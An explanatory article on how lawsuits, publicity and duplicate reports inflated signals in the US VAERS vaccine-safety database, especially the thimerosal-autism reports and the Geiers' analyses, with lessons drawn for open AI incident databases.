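# Litigation-related reports in VAERS and what they mean for open AI incident databases

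## How open incident reporting works and what counts as a signal

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is a US government database of health problems reported after vaccination. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run it together since 1990. Anyone can submit a report, and it enters the database before anyone has confirmed that the event happened or that the vaccine caused it. Writers on drug safety call this passive or spontaneous reporting. "Open reporting" is plainer and also fits the public databases that collect accounts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI).

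An open reporting system receives whatever reports people have a reason to send, and a lawsuit is one such reason. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, found that most of the then-recent VAERS reports in a few narrow categories, including those about the vaccine preservative thimerosal, were related to litigation. A litigation-related report may be true or false, and the person who filed it may not be a lawyer. But researchers, courts and journalists count reports, and litigation can raise the count even when nobody's health has changed.

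### Why regulators accept unverified reports

Trials before licensing are too small to find rare harms. Suppose a vaccine injures one child in 10,000. In a trial that vaccinates 10,000 children, there would be one injury on average, and about a 37% chance of none. Even two or three cases would be hard to tell apart from the illnesses that infants get anyway. The harm becomes visible only after hundreds of thousands of children have had the vaccine, and by then each month of delay means more injuries.

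Regulators ask for reports before anyone has proved that a vaccine caused the harm. A doctor with one odd case usually cannot know whether the vaccine was responsible. The official VAERS guide to interpreting the data explains that most infant vaccinations fall between two and six months of age, when babies are also at greatest risk of high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death syndrome, so some will fall ill just after a vaccination by coincidence. The guide therefore encourages vaccine providers to report every adverse event, whether or not they suspect the vaccine. Whoever holds all the reports can then look for patterns that no single doctor could see.

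CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* calls such a pattern, or an unusually high number of reports, a "signal". A signal justifies an investigation, typically a study that compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but it does not show that the product caused the harm. CDC adds that most events people report to VAERS turn out, on investigation, not to be associated with vaccination.

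*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It recommends adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so someone has to monitor what happens after release.

### What happens to a VAERS report

VAERS grew out of the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, according to an archived VAERS question-and-answer page. Congress wanted to compensate people whom vaccines may have injured and to ease the liability fears that were threatening vaccine supply. The Act set up a no-fault compensation program, often called the vaccine court, in which claimants file against the government, not the manufacturer. The program has awarded roughly $5 billion across about 12,300 claims since 1988, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*,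 a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A VAERS report is not a claim for compensation, but the same Act created both the duty to report and the main route to compensation.

Anyone may report to VAERS, including patients, parents, doctors, lawyers and strangers. The 1986 Act requires health-care providers to report certain events that follow certain vaccines within set periods, along with any event that the package insert lists as a reason to withhold further doses. Manufacturers have a broader duty to pass on the adverse events reported to them.

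Once a report arrives, coders turn its wording into standard "Preferred Terms" from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which has more than 17,000 of them, according to the VAERS data use guide (2025). One report can carry several terms. The coding makes reports searchable, but it can also make them look more clinical than they are. *Adverse events after vaccination among HIV-positive persons, 1990–2016*, a study using VAERS data, cautions that the terms are not medically confirmed diagnoses. A report may be coded for autism only because the person who wrote it used the word.

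Follow-up depends on seriousness, which federal rules define by outcome:

- death or life-threatening illness
- a hospital stay, or a longer one than planned
- permanent disability
- a birth defect

VAERS staff routinely request medical records for serious reports that don't come from manufacturers. Manufacturers must do their own follow-up before they file, so their reports often come without records. Both kinds of follow-up depend on what doctors and families provide, and sometimes VAERS never receives the diagnosis.

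The public sees less VAERS data than CDC and FDA do, though the gap has narrowed. As of January 2025, the public data included only the initial report, not the follow-up information that the agencies use in their own reviews (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Since May 2025, the public files have also included later reports about the same patient and dose, whether from the first reporter or someone else. In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform that displays VAERS data alongside reports on drugs and cosmetics. The FDA said the platform would publish reports in real time, whereas earlier systems had published them quarterly.

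The VAERS reporting page has warned that knowingly filing a false report violates federal law (18 U.S. Code § 1001) and can bring a fine and imprisonment. The trade publication Pharma Now describes the offence as requiring an intent to mislead the Department of Health and Human Services. A parent who sincerely but wrongly blames a vaccine therefore commits no offence, and neither does a lawyer who passes on that parent's account in good faith. The law deters fabricated reports but does not prevent one lawsuit from producing many honest ones.

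### The rotavirus vaccine, 1998–1999

The best-known success of VAERS concerns RotaShield, the first vaccine licensed in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials before licensing, intussusception, a blockage in which one stretch of bowel slides inside the next, occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 controls. The difference was not statistically significant, but it led the manufacturer to list the condition as a possible reaction in the package insert and CDC's advisory committee to ask for surveillance. Doctors who reported to VAERS therefore had some idea what to look for.

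RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, was licensed on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, VAERS held 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. X-rays had confirmed all 15. Eight infants needed surgery to free the bowel, and all 15 recovered.

CDC could try to judge whether 15 cases was a lot because it had a denominator, the number of doses given, which the manufacturer estimated at 1.5 million. If each dose opens one week of observation, that makes about 28,800 infant-years. Hospital records from New York gave a normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, so just under 15 cases would be expected by chance in the week after a dose. CDC gave a range of 14 to 16. VAERS had 12 cases with onset in that week, so the raw count showed no excess.

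The investigators had two other reasons for concern. Reporting to VAERS is incomplete, so there were probably more than the 12 known cases. The cases also clustered, with 13 of the 15 following the first of three doses and most beginning within days of vaccination. CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, notes that VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the preceding eight years.

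CDC then looked at data that did not depend on voluntary reporting. At the health-care organization Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never received the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in that week was 292. Both figures were based on a handful of infants, and the Kaiser result could have been due to chance. CDC wrote that the evidence suggested but did not establish a causal link, and on July 16, 1999, it advised doctors to postpone the vaccine.

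The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 matched controls and found the condition 37 times more likely three to seven days after a first dose. Another followed 463,277 children and found it 30 times more likely. The excess risk was between one case in 5,000 and one in 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, less than 14 months after licensing.

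Reports kept arriving after the July announcement, and by the end of December VAERS had 112, all of cases that began before mid-August. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (Zanardi, Haber and colleagues, 2001) reports 98 confirmed cases, 60 of them within a week of vaccination, compared with the 7 to 16 expected by chance. Publicity probably prompted many of the late reports, and most of them were confirmed. A surge after publicity can therefore consist largely of true cases that had gone unreported.

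Intussusception was a favorable case for detection, though, because it is distinctive, an X-ray can confirm it, and it came within days of the dose at a rate of roughly one per 10,000. Paralysis from the oral polio vaccine was far rarer, at one case per 750,000 to 1.2 million doses. CDC said disorders with a delayed or gradual onset are harder to evaluate, and gave autism as its example.

### The proportional reporting ratio

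Analysts often have no count of doses, so they compare reports with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set out a simple way to do this with data from the Yellow Card scheme, the British counterpart of the US reporting systems. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of one product's reports that mention an event, divided by the same share for all other products:

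$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here *a* is the number of reports on the product that mention the event and *b* is the number that do not, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other products combined. A PRR of 1 means the event appears in the same share of the product's reports as of other products' reports.

Evans and colleagues counted a product-event pair as a signal if it had at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the product and event were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about one time in twenty. Among 15 newly marketed drugs with heavy reporting, these thresholds yielded 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% probably reflected the disease under treatment, and 17% needed further evaluation.

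Suppose, as an invented example of how this can go wrong, that vaccine X has 1,000 reports, 10 of which mention autism, and all other vaccines together have 20,000, 200 of which do. Then 60 litigation-related autism reports about vaccine X arrive.

| | Autism reports | All reports | Share | PRR for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other vaccines | 200 | 20,000 | 1.0% | – |
| Vaccine X before the lawsuits | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
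| Vaccine X after the lawsuits | 70 | 1,060 | 6.6% | 6.6 |

The PRR rises from 1.0 to about 6.6 and chi-square from zero to about 250, though no more children are ill. The reports may all be accurate, with all 60 children having autism and having received vaccine X. The figures rose because these children's families, or someone acting for them, had a reason to report, and families whose children had other vaccines did not.

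Fewer than sixty extra reports would be enough. Eleven would bring vaccine X to 21 in 1,011 reports, which passes all three thresholds.

The added reports also distort the PRRs for other events. Imagine that fainting appears in 20 of the original 1,000 reports on X and in 1% of reports on other vaccines, so its PRR is 2.0. The 60 autism reports prompted by the lawsuit do not mention fainting, but they raise the total to 1,060, which lowers the PRR for fainting to 1.89, below the threshold for a possible signal.

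Shrinkage, a standard statistical remedy for unreliable ratios, does not help here. It corrects for the extreme ratios that small counts can produce. If 0.1 reports are expected and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 10. Shrinkage pulls such ratios toward 1, strongly when counts are small and only slightly when they are large. A simple version adds one half to both the observed and the expected number, which turns that 10 into 1.5/0.6, or 2.5. For vaccine X, the observed number is 70 and the expected number is 10.6 (1% of 1,060), so shrinkage lowers the ratio only from 6.6 to 6.4.

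The correction is tiny because the method treats each report as separate evidence and therefore gives more weight to larger counts. Sixty reports from a single source violate that assumption, and six hundred would violate it further while making the estimate look more reliable. An analyst needs to know where the reports came from to correct the bias.

### Three weaknesses

Open reporting lacks a denominator, is susceptible to stimulated reporting, and collects duplicates. These weaknesses matter most when money or blame depends on the count.

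A count of reports cannot become a rate without a denominator, which is the number of people exposed or of uses made. Seventy reports after 100,000 doses is a rate 500 times higher than seventy after 50 million. CDC says that the number of people who received a vaccine is usually unavailable, with the COVID-19 vaccines a notable exception. The numerator is also uncertain, because many people who have a reaction never report it. In the rotavirus case, CDC estimated that about half of the cases went unreported, even though the illness puts infants in the hospital. The PRR avoids the need for a denominator by comparing a product's reports with other reports, so it depends on everyone reporting for much the same reasons.

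Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, advertising or lawsuits, without a rise in the underlying events. CDC acknowledges that media attention affects the number of reports, and that the extra reports make real patterns harder to detect. Payment could have a similar effect. In October 2026 the US health department proposed to pay physicians for reporting suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS. The physician Jake Scott, in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, objected that a billing code would increase recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose, because it would pay physicians for an attribution that nobody verifies. Scott did not object to making VAERS easier to use. Underreporting is a real defect that more reports might reduce, but a count alone does not show whether a new report is a case the system used to miss or a coincidence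 that someone now has a reason to report.

Duplicates arise when several people report the same event. A mother, her child's pediatrician and the manufacturer may each file a report. A lawsuit can add duplicates when a lawyer reports a case and the company reports it again on receiving the complaint. Until May 2025, the public VAERS files held only the first report for each combination of patient, vaccine and dose. They now include later reports too, and the VAERS guide warns that these describe events already in the data. Counting each row as a separate event will therefore give too high a total. If the 60 new reports on vaccine X came from 30 children, each reported twice, the correct PRR would be about 3.9.

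## Autism and thimerosal reports in VAERS, 1999 to 2006

Two vaccine disputes led to litigation-related reports in VAERS within a few years of each other. People blamed a Lyme disease vaccine for arthritis, and in a far larger dispute, parents blamed the mercury-based preservative thimerosal for autism. Goodman and Nordin's study, *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, is mainly about the thimerosal dispute, but its main count excludes Lyme reports, so the Lyme case comes first here.

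### The Lyme vaccine LYMErix

SmithKline Beecham began selling LYMErix, the first vaccine against Lyme disease, in the United States at the end of 1998. Lyme disease is a tick-borne bacterial infection that can cause arthritis. *The year that shaped the outcome of the OspA vaccine* describes an FDA advisory meeting in May 1998 at which the lead investigator of the company's trial presented a theory that the vaccine might cause arthritis too. LYMErix worked by provoking an immune response to a protein on the surface of the bacterium. That protein resembles one on human white blood cells, so the theory was that in people with certain genes, the immune response might also attack the human protein and inflame the joints.

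In December 1999, a Philadelphia law firm filed a class action against the company on behalf of people who believed the vaccine had harmed them. By the end of October 2000, VAERS had 1,048 reports on LYMErix, and about 1.45 million doses had been distributed, according to the FDA's *LYMErix® Safety Data Reported to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*. Of those reports, 85 were serious, and 133 carried one of three codes for arthritis. Coders went by each report's wording, so the codes covered both cases documented by a doctor and claims of arthritis without such documentation. The FDA listed attorneys among the people who send reports to VAERS but did not count their reports separately.

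The FDA's reviewers looked for a pattern in onset times that chance would not produce. If the first dose primed an immune reaction and the second set it off, cases should have appeared soon after the second, but the onset times were scattered. Of the reports coded simply as arthritis, 32 followed the second dose and 25 followed the first. The reviewers pointed out that an unrelated illness had more time to appear after the second dose, because the third dose comes eleven months later, while only one month separates the first two. They did not find a causal link with arthritis, and neither did the FDA's outside advisers in January 2001, according to the 2026 review *Lessons Unlearned*.

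The FDA reviewers also saw that the theory could affect who reported. Nineteen reports concerned people who said they had the suspect gene type. These people may have been more likely to report because they had heard they were at risk, and people with sore joints were more likely to have had the genetic test. The reviewers warned against comparing their share of the reports with their share of the population.

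The manufacturer withdrew LYMErix in 2002, citing poor sales. *Vaccination against Lyme disease*, a review, also mentions the need for repeated boosters but gives the public's reaction as the most likely main cause. It is now impossible to separate the VAERS reports' effect on that reaction from the effects of the theory and the lawsuit. As of February 2026, LYMErix was the only Lyme vaccine ever approved for people, according to *The Lyme Disease Vaccine Paradox*.

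### From a precaution to thousands of claims

Thimerosal is about half mercury by weight, and manufacturers had used it in some vaccines since the 1930s. In 1999 the FDA calculated that the expanding infant vaccine schedule could expose a child to more mercury than some federal guidelines allowed. Those guidelines were for methylmercury, but thimerosal breaks down into ethylmercury, a related but much less studied compound.

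In July 1999 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service called for the removal of thimerosal from infant vaccines "as soon as possible", but told parents to keep using the vaccines available. Melinda Wharton, then acting deputy director of CDC's immunization program, wrote in *Vaccines, Thimerosal, and Autism in California* (2006) that some infants could have received as much as 187.5 micrograms of mercury from vaccines in their first seven months. She reported that exposure fell markedly by 2001 and that the last infant lots with thimerosal as a preservative had expired by early 2003.

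A separate theory, from a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which does not contain thimerosal. The paper described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. In April 2001, an article by another group described autism as a form of mercury poisoning. Some families' lawyers later combined the two theories, arguing that thimerosal weakened a child's immune system, letting the measles virus in the MMR vaccine persist and damage the brain.

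Parents began to file autism claims in the vaccine court in 2001, according to *Omnibus Autism Proceeding* (2008), the US health department's account of the litigation. In July 2002 the court pooled these claims so that a few test cases could settle whether vaccines can cause autism. Petitions of all kinds rose from 164 in fiscal year 2000 to 957 in 2002 and 2,592 in 2003. By May 2008 families had filed more than 5,300 autism claims.

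### What Goodman and Nordin counted

Goodman and Nordin downloaded the public VAERS files in July 2004 and searched the reports from 1990 through 2003 for signs of a legal claim. The surgeon David Gorski, who blogs as Orac, gives the fullest public summary of their method in *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database* (Orac, 2006). According to Gorski, they looked for records that mentioned thimerosal, mercury or autism, especially alongside words such as "lawyer", "legal", "attorney" or "litigate". They dropped records in which "legal" appeared only as part of "legal guardian". They also excluded well-known allergic reactions to thimerosal, which were unrelated to the dispute. They then reviewed all reports of the six symptoms most common in the litigation-related group: overdose, neuropathy, autism, "mental retardation" (the database's term at the time), joint pain and speech disorder.

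Leaving out Lyme disease, the search found 7 litigation-related reports in 2000, 213 in 2002 and 108 in 2003. The authors attributed the drop in 2003 to delays in preparing the public files. The reports were concentrated in a few categories:

| Category of report | Earlier share related to litigation | Share in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0% (1999) | 35% |
| Thimerosal, excluding allergic reactions | 0% (2000) | 87% |
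| "Mental retardation" | – | about 50% |

Most of the recent reports of overdose and neuropathy were also litigation-related. "Overdose" probably appears on this list because claimants alleged an overdose of mercury and the coders recorded that allegation as a clinical term.

These shares are large, but they represent few reports. *Surveillance for Safety After Immunization*, by Zhou, Pool and colleagues, gives a total of 128,717 VAERS reports from 1991 through 2001, or about 11,700 a year. The 213 litigation-related reports of 2002 would be less than 2% of an average year. If they included 87% of the non-allergic thimerosal reports, then VAERS received at most about 245 such thimerosal reports in 2002. By the same reasoning, it received at most about 610 autism reports. A researcher studying that year's non-allergic thimerosal reports would therefore have been working mostly with reports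 that mentioned a legal claim, even though litigation had little effect on the total number of reports.

The 87% figure needs some care because the search selected reports by the word "thimerosal". Those reports were always likely to come from people who knew the theory, since someone describing a child's symptoms has no particular reason to name the preservative unless they are a parent or lawyer preparing a thimerosal claim. The 35% figure for autism is a better measure of litigation's share of reports about an illness, because a family would mention autism with or without a lawyer.

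Removing the litigation-related reports would not have removed all the bias from the record either. Orac reports the VAERS study's finding that three-quarters of the autism reports from 1990 to 2001 came in after the *Lancet* paper, and two-thirds after the 1999 call to remove thimerosal. The search found no litigation-related autism reports in 1999 and only seven non-Lyme litigation-related reports of any kind in 2000. So autism reports surged before litigation contributed much, probably because of publicity and the growing number of children diagnosed.

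The search could wrongly count a report as litigation-related if a parent mentioned an attorney in passing but would have reported anyway, and it could miss a claimant who never used a legal word. The authors thought it missed more reports than it wrongly counted. CDC staff had told them that some VAERS reports arose from the vaccine court's compensation program, and their code could identify only a subset of these. They tried to write code that would find the rest and failed.

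### Who filed the reports

According to the study's most quoted passage, the findings raise a question about "possible misuse of VAERS in the litigation process". Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, went further, alleging that lawyers deliberately submitted their clients' cases to VAERS, that the database then showed a worrying rise in reports, and that this rise contributed to the lawsuits.

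The study cannot support so specific a charge, because a word search finds reports that mention a legal claim but does not establish who sent them or why. A lawyer may have filed for a client, a parent may have filed and mentioned the lawyer, or a manufacturer may have passed on a family's complaint, as its reporting duty required. Some reports also came from the government's own compensation program, as the CDC staff explained. Reports that exist because families used that official route are hardly misuse, though they distort a trend just as much.

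The number of petitions gives a rough check on whether lawyers reported systematically. Families filed 957 petitions of all kinds in fiscal year 2002. Even if each of that year's 213 litigation-related reports came from a different petitioner, they would cover only 22% of the petitions. Either most petitioners never reported to VAERS, which counts against a general practice of filing for every client, or their reports contained none of the search terms, which would mean that the study missed most litigation-related reports. The published counts do not show which is right.

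Overall figures on who reports to VAERS are a poor guide to who filed the autism reports. Zhou and colleagues found that manufacturers sent 36.2% of all reports from 1991 through 2001, state and local health departments 27.6%, and health-care providers 20.0%. Patients and parents sent only 4.2% directly, and a group labelled "others" sent 7.3%. But Wharton cites a study by Woo and colleagues showing that many of the autism reports from 1990 to 2001 came from concerned parents.

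Some encouragement to report came from autism advocacy groups rather than lawyers. James Laidler, a physician who wrote about autism treatments, said in July 2005 that since at least 1998 these groups had urged people to report their autistic children, and those of relatives and friends, to VAERS as injured by thimerosal. He thought the groups had "all the best intentions" but had filled the database with duplicate and spurious reports. He gave no count. If he was right about the practice, several people could have reported the same child, each sincerely believing their own report.

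Laidler had also tested the system himself, according to his account quoted in Orac (2005), *On the uselessness of chelation therapy for autism, update*. He reported to VAERS that an influenza vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and VAERS entered the report in its database. A VAERS representative contacted him because the event was so unusual, discussed the limits of the data, and asked for permission to delete the record. Laidler agreed. He believed the report would otherwise have stayed in the database.

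The test is a single anecdote, but Wharton repeated it in a footnote to the CDC presentation and did not dispute it. It shows that someone was reading the reports, at least closely enough to notice one about a man turning into the Hulk. A false report that a vaccine had caused a two-year-old's autism would not have stood out, and medical records could confirm the autism without showing what caused it. The test does not show how many people had lied. Goodman and Nordin did not check whether any of the litigation-related reports were false, and their results do not depend on whether any were.

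Adventures in Autism's *July 30, 2005* (2005), a blog post by a mother who was treating her son for mercury poisoning, reproduced Laidler's article and contested much of it. But she agreed with Laidler that VAERS was a poor source for studies of autism. She thought the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination and medical records at several health-care organizations, was a better source, and complained that CDC had kept independent researchers out of the Datalink.

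### The Geiers' papers

Mark Geier, a physician in Maryland, and his son David published a series of papers that used VAERS to argue that thimerosal caused autism. In their 2006 paper, they disclosed that both had been consultants in the vaccine court and in civil lawsuits over vaccines, and that Mark had also been an expert witness in both. Orac wrote that litigants often offered the Geiers' papers as evidence. The US health department hired David in 2025 to work on vaccine data.

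Legal claims led to reports in VAERS, the Geiers analyzed the database, and their analyses were then used in the disputes that had produced some of the reports. Each step is documented to some degree, but nobody has shown how many litigation-related reports are in the Geiers' counts. The number probably differs from paper to paper, because the first came early in the surge and the later ones after it.

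Geier and Geier (2003), in *Neurodevelopmental Disorders after Thimerosal-Containing Vaccines*, compared two kinds of DTaP, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Some manufacturers preserved theirs with thimerosal and one did not. The Geiers found 6.0 times as many autism reports per dose with thimerosal as without it. The ratios were 6.1 for mental retardation and 2.2 for speech disorders.

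The ratio of 6.0 is based on very few reports, with 18 autism reports after the thimerosal vaccines and one after the vaccine without it. The ratio implies about three times as many doses with thimerosal as without, so equal rates would have meant six reports in the second group instead of one. A second report in that group would have cut the ratio to 3.0, and a third to 2.0.

The children who received doses without thimerosal also generally had less time to be diagnosed. The doses with thimerosal were given from 1992 through 2000 and those without it from 1997 through 2000, and the Geiers submitted the paper in August 2002. They later put the median age at an autism diagnosis at about four, so many of the children in the second group would still have been too young for a diagnosis. The Geiers presented the difference in years as a strength, because most of the thimerosal doses came before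 the publicity. But people can report an old vaccination at any time, so the date of the dose does not show whether the reporter had seen the publicity.

The next large analysis counted many more autism reports. *A meta-analysis epidemiological assessment of neurodevelopmental disorders following vaccines* (Geier and Geier, 2006) used reports entered in VAERS by the end of May 2005, well after the rise that Goodman and Nordin found. For thimerosal-free DTaP given from 1997 through 2000, the 2003 paper had one autism report. The 2006 paper, with a slightly wider definition of autism, had 18 for the same vaccine and years. Reports for the thimerosal-containing vaccines rose from 18 to 84, even though the later paper covered fewer years of doses. The number of doses given in those years had not changed between the two papers, but more of the children had a diagnosis and more people were reporting.

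The 2006 paper also included older combination vaccines. Across all the vaccines, the Geiers counted 89 autism reports in the group with more mercury and 44 in the group with less. After adjustment, they estimated that the odds of an autism report were 1.56 times higher in the group with more mercury. They removed duplicates by looking for repeated VAERS identification numbers. This would catch two copies of one record, but not separate reports from a mother and a grandmother about the same child, unless VAERS staff had already matched them.

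### Why the biases need not cancel

The Geiers had a serious answer to the objection that VAERS is unreliable. Geier, Hooker and colleagues (2013) put it most plainly in *A two-phase study evaluating the relationship between Thimerosal-containing vaccine administration*, writing that almost all the shortcomings of VAERS "would apply equally" to vaccines given to similar populations. If people report only one case in a hundred for both vaccines, the ratio between the vaccines is still right. The argument therefore did not require the reports to be complete or even accurate. The Geiers could also point out that CDC researchers had compared two whooping-cough vaccines in VAERS in much the same way.

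The argument can be written as an equation. Let *r* be the true rate of autism per dose and *p* the chance that someone reports a given case. For vaccines A and B, the ratio of the reported rates is

$$\frac{r_A \, p_A}{r_B \, p_B} = \frac{r_A}{r_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

The last fraction is 1 only if the two chances of reporting are equal. In that case, the reports give the true ratio, however few there are.

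Litigation over a single ingredient can distort this comparison. Suppose that autism is equally common after A and B, but only A contains thimerosal. A family whose child received A has a possible legal claim, a lawyer interested in it, and perhaps a support group urging them to report. If those pressures double the chance of a report, the ratio is 2.0 even though thimerosal does not raise the risk of autism. The same kind of difference in reporting inflated the PRR in the earlier example of vaccine X.

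The Geiers tested for bias with control events, conditions that nobody blamed on mercury. They reasoned that if people were simply reporting more about thimerosal vaccines, reports of these conditions would rise too. In the 2013 paper, the ratio was 2.02 for autism and 1.06 for febrile seizures. The test would detect a general eagerness to report one vaccine, but a lawsuit about thimerosal and autism does not make anyone more likely to report a febrile seizure. The lawsuit and real harm from thimerosal would both produce the pattern in the paper, a high ratio for autism and a normal one for seizures, so the control events cannot be used to distinguish between them.

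The first of two further arguments in the 2006 paper was that all seven neurodevelopmental outcomes it examined had raised ratios, which seemed too consistent for a bias that affected only autism reports. But one outcome was the total, and the other six overlapped. The six codes appear 597 times in 374 reports, so many children counted toward more than one outcome. Families' claims also covered developmental disorders that resemble autism.

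The second was about timing. Geier and Geier noted that 33 of the 133 autism reports had reached VAERS before the April 2001 article that linked mercury in vaccines with autism, which they called a significant number. The other 100, or three-quarters, came afterward. Among the children vaccinated earliest, from 1994 through 1997, the share that came before the article was higher, at 33 of 53 reports. Their discussion of reporting bias covers publicity but not lawsuits, although they submitted the paper two months after Goodman and Nordin's appeared.

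However, the ratio shrank as reports came in, when it should have grown if thimerosal lawsuits had mainly added reports about thimerosal vaccines. For DTaP alone, the counts and doses in the 2006 paper give a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 6.0 in 2003. One reason may be that the groups were never fully separate. A child who had thimerosal-free DTaP could still have received thimerosal in the hepatitis B vaccine, and a claim about MMR did not depend on the brand of DTaP. Litigation probably raised reporting in both groups, by amounts that nobody measured.

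Splitting the same counts by manufacturer reveals more than the overall ratio does. The rates below are calculated from the numbers of reports and doses the Geiers published.

| DTaP given 1997–2000 | Thimerosal preservative | Autism reports | Doses (millions) | Reports per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth-Lederle | Yes | 49 | 20.8 | 2.4 |
| Aventis Pasteur | Yes | 35 | 32.8 | 1.1 |
| GlaxoSmithKline | No | 18 | 16.9 | 1.1 |

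The Aventis vaccine, which contained thimerosal, had the same overall rate of autism reports as the thimerosal-free GlaxoSmithKline vaccine, and a lower rate in three of the four years. The excess came entirely from Wyeth-Lederle's vaccine, so thimerosal is a poor explanation for it. These are crude rates from small numbers, and it is unclear why one company's vaccine had twice as many reports. The reason might be where doctors used it, how the company handled complaints, or which families had lawyers. The 2013 paper compared only the Wyeth-Lederle and GlaxoSmithKline vaccines, from 1998 through 2000, and its ratio of 2.02 reflects that choice.

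In March 2006 the Geiers published another paper, this time arguing that autism reports to VAERS had fallen between 2002 and 2005 as thimerosal disappeared from infant vaccines. Wharton replied that people report conditions they believe vaccines cause, so the number of autism reports reflects concern rather than how common autism is. Her list of common errors in using VAERS included calculating relative risks with other vaccines as "control groups", which was the Geiers' basic method. Reports would also be expected to fall after a burst of claims had passed, whether or not thimerosal had any effect.

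The Geiers' second source of evidence for the decline was the number of people with autism receiving services from the state of California. They subtracted each quarter's total from the next and called the difference new cases. Wharton showed that the difference also depends on how many people leave. From 2002 to 2004, the caseload grew more slowly because departures rose from 199 to 791 a year, while the number of new clients hardly changed, from 3,524 to 3,554.

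### The Institute of Medicine and the vaccine court

In 2004, an Institute of Medicine committee rejected the VAERS papers without knowing how many of the reports were litigation-related. Its report, *Immunization Safety Review*, concluded that the evidence "favors rejection" of a causal link between thimerosal-containing vaccines and autism. This was the strongest negative conclusion on the committee's scale, because the committee considered the complete absence of a link virtually impossible to prove. In 2001, it had found the evidence inadequate to decide either way.

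Five studies from four countries had changed its view, and none relied on voluntary reports of vaccine injury. One used doctors' records to follow 100,572 British children, 104 of whom had an autism diagnosis. Each additional dose of thimerosal-containing vaccine by six months of age multiplied the risk of autism by 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.12). That result is very hard to reconcile with a true effect near the Geiers' 6.0, or even 1.56.

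The Institute of Medicine committee called the Geiers' VAERS studies "uninterpretable". It objected to drawing any conclusions about cause from passive reports. It also found that the Geiers had not followed the CDC method they cited. CDC's researchers had used survey data to estimate how many children of each age received each dose, and had corrected for the season. The Geiers used the number of doses distributed, without adjusting for age or season. They did not say how they assigned children to levels of mercury exposure, and they set no limit on the time between a vaccination and the onset of symptoms. In one paper, the Geiers reported that the mercury in DTaP explained 98% of the variation in autism rates. The committee thought this improbable, because it would leave only 2% for genes and everything else. The figure was so high partly because the Geiers had fitted a line through a few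 averages, which hides most of the variation between children.

The vaccine court did not issue its first rulings until February 12, 2009, in three test cases on the theory that thimerosal and the MMR vaccine together cause autism. According to George Washington University's *Vaccines and Autism* (2009), the court had received 939 medical articles, 50 expert reports and testimony from 28 experts, whereas a typical vaccine case involves about ten articles and no more than six experts. The judges, known as special masters, ruled against all three families. One wrote that it was "not a close case". In March 2010, the special masters also rejected the theory that thimerosal alone causes autism, in three more test cases.

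Two other cases had gone better for the families. In 2007 the court found that the MMR vaccine had caused brain inflammation in a boy named Bailey Banks, and that this had led to a developmental disorder related to autism. In 2008 the family of Hannah Poling won compensation on the ground that vaccines had aggravated an underlying disorder of her cells' energy supply, leaving her with features of autism. Both decisions depended on the child's own medical history. George Washington University notes that finding that vaccines aggravated an existing disorder is very different from finding that they caused it.

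More than 5,500 families had filed autism claims by the time of the first rulings. The rulings did not change or remove the reports in VAERS, and anyone could still search them. Geier and colleagues searched them in June 2013, more than three years after the court had rejected the thimerosal theory, and presented the result as new evidence for the theory.

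## VAERS since the COVID-19 pandemic

VAERS received about 11,700 reports a year in the 1990s and roughly 50,000 US reports a year just before the pandemic. In 2021, when most American adults were first vaccinated against COVID-19, it received more than 700,000. Lawyers had little to do with the increase, because a 2005 law shields the makers of vaccines used in a declared emergency from almost all US lawsuits, and people who blame a COVID-19 vaccine for an injury apply to a separate federal fund instead of the vaccine court. Activists were the first to use the new reports as evidence against the vaccines, and senior health officials began doing so in 2025.

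### Why reports rose in 2021

The most obvious reason is the number of doses. *Safety of mRNA vaccines administered during the initial 6 months of the US COVID-19 vaccination programme* (Rosenblum et al., 2022) counted about 299 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines by mid-June 2021 and 340,522 VAERS reports, or about one for every 880 doses. About 92% were not serious, and 4,496 were reports of deaths.

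The duty to report had also grown. The earlier requirement, restated in a Federal Register (2017) notice, covered a limited set of events. The emergency authorizations for the COVID-19 vaccines required health-care providers to report every death and every other serious adverse event after vaccination, whether or not they suspected the vaccine had caused it.

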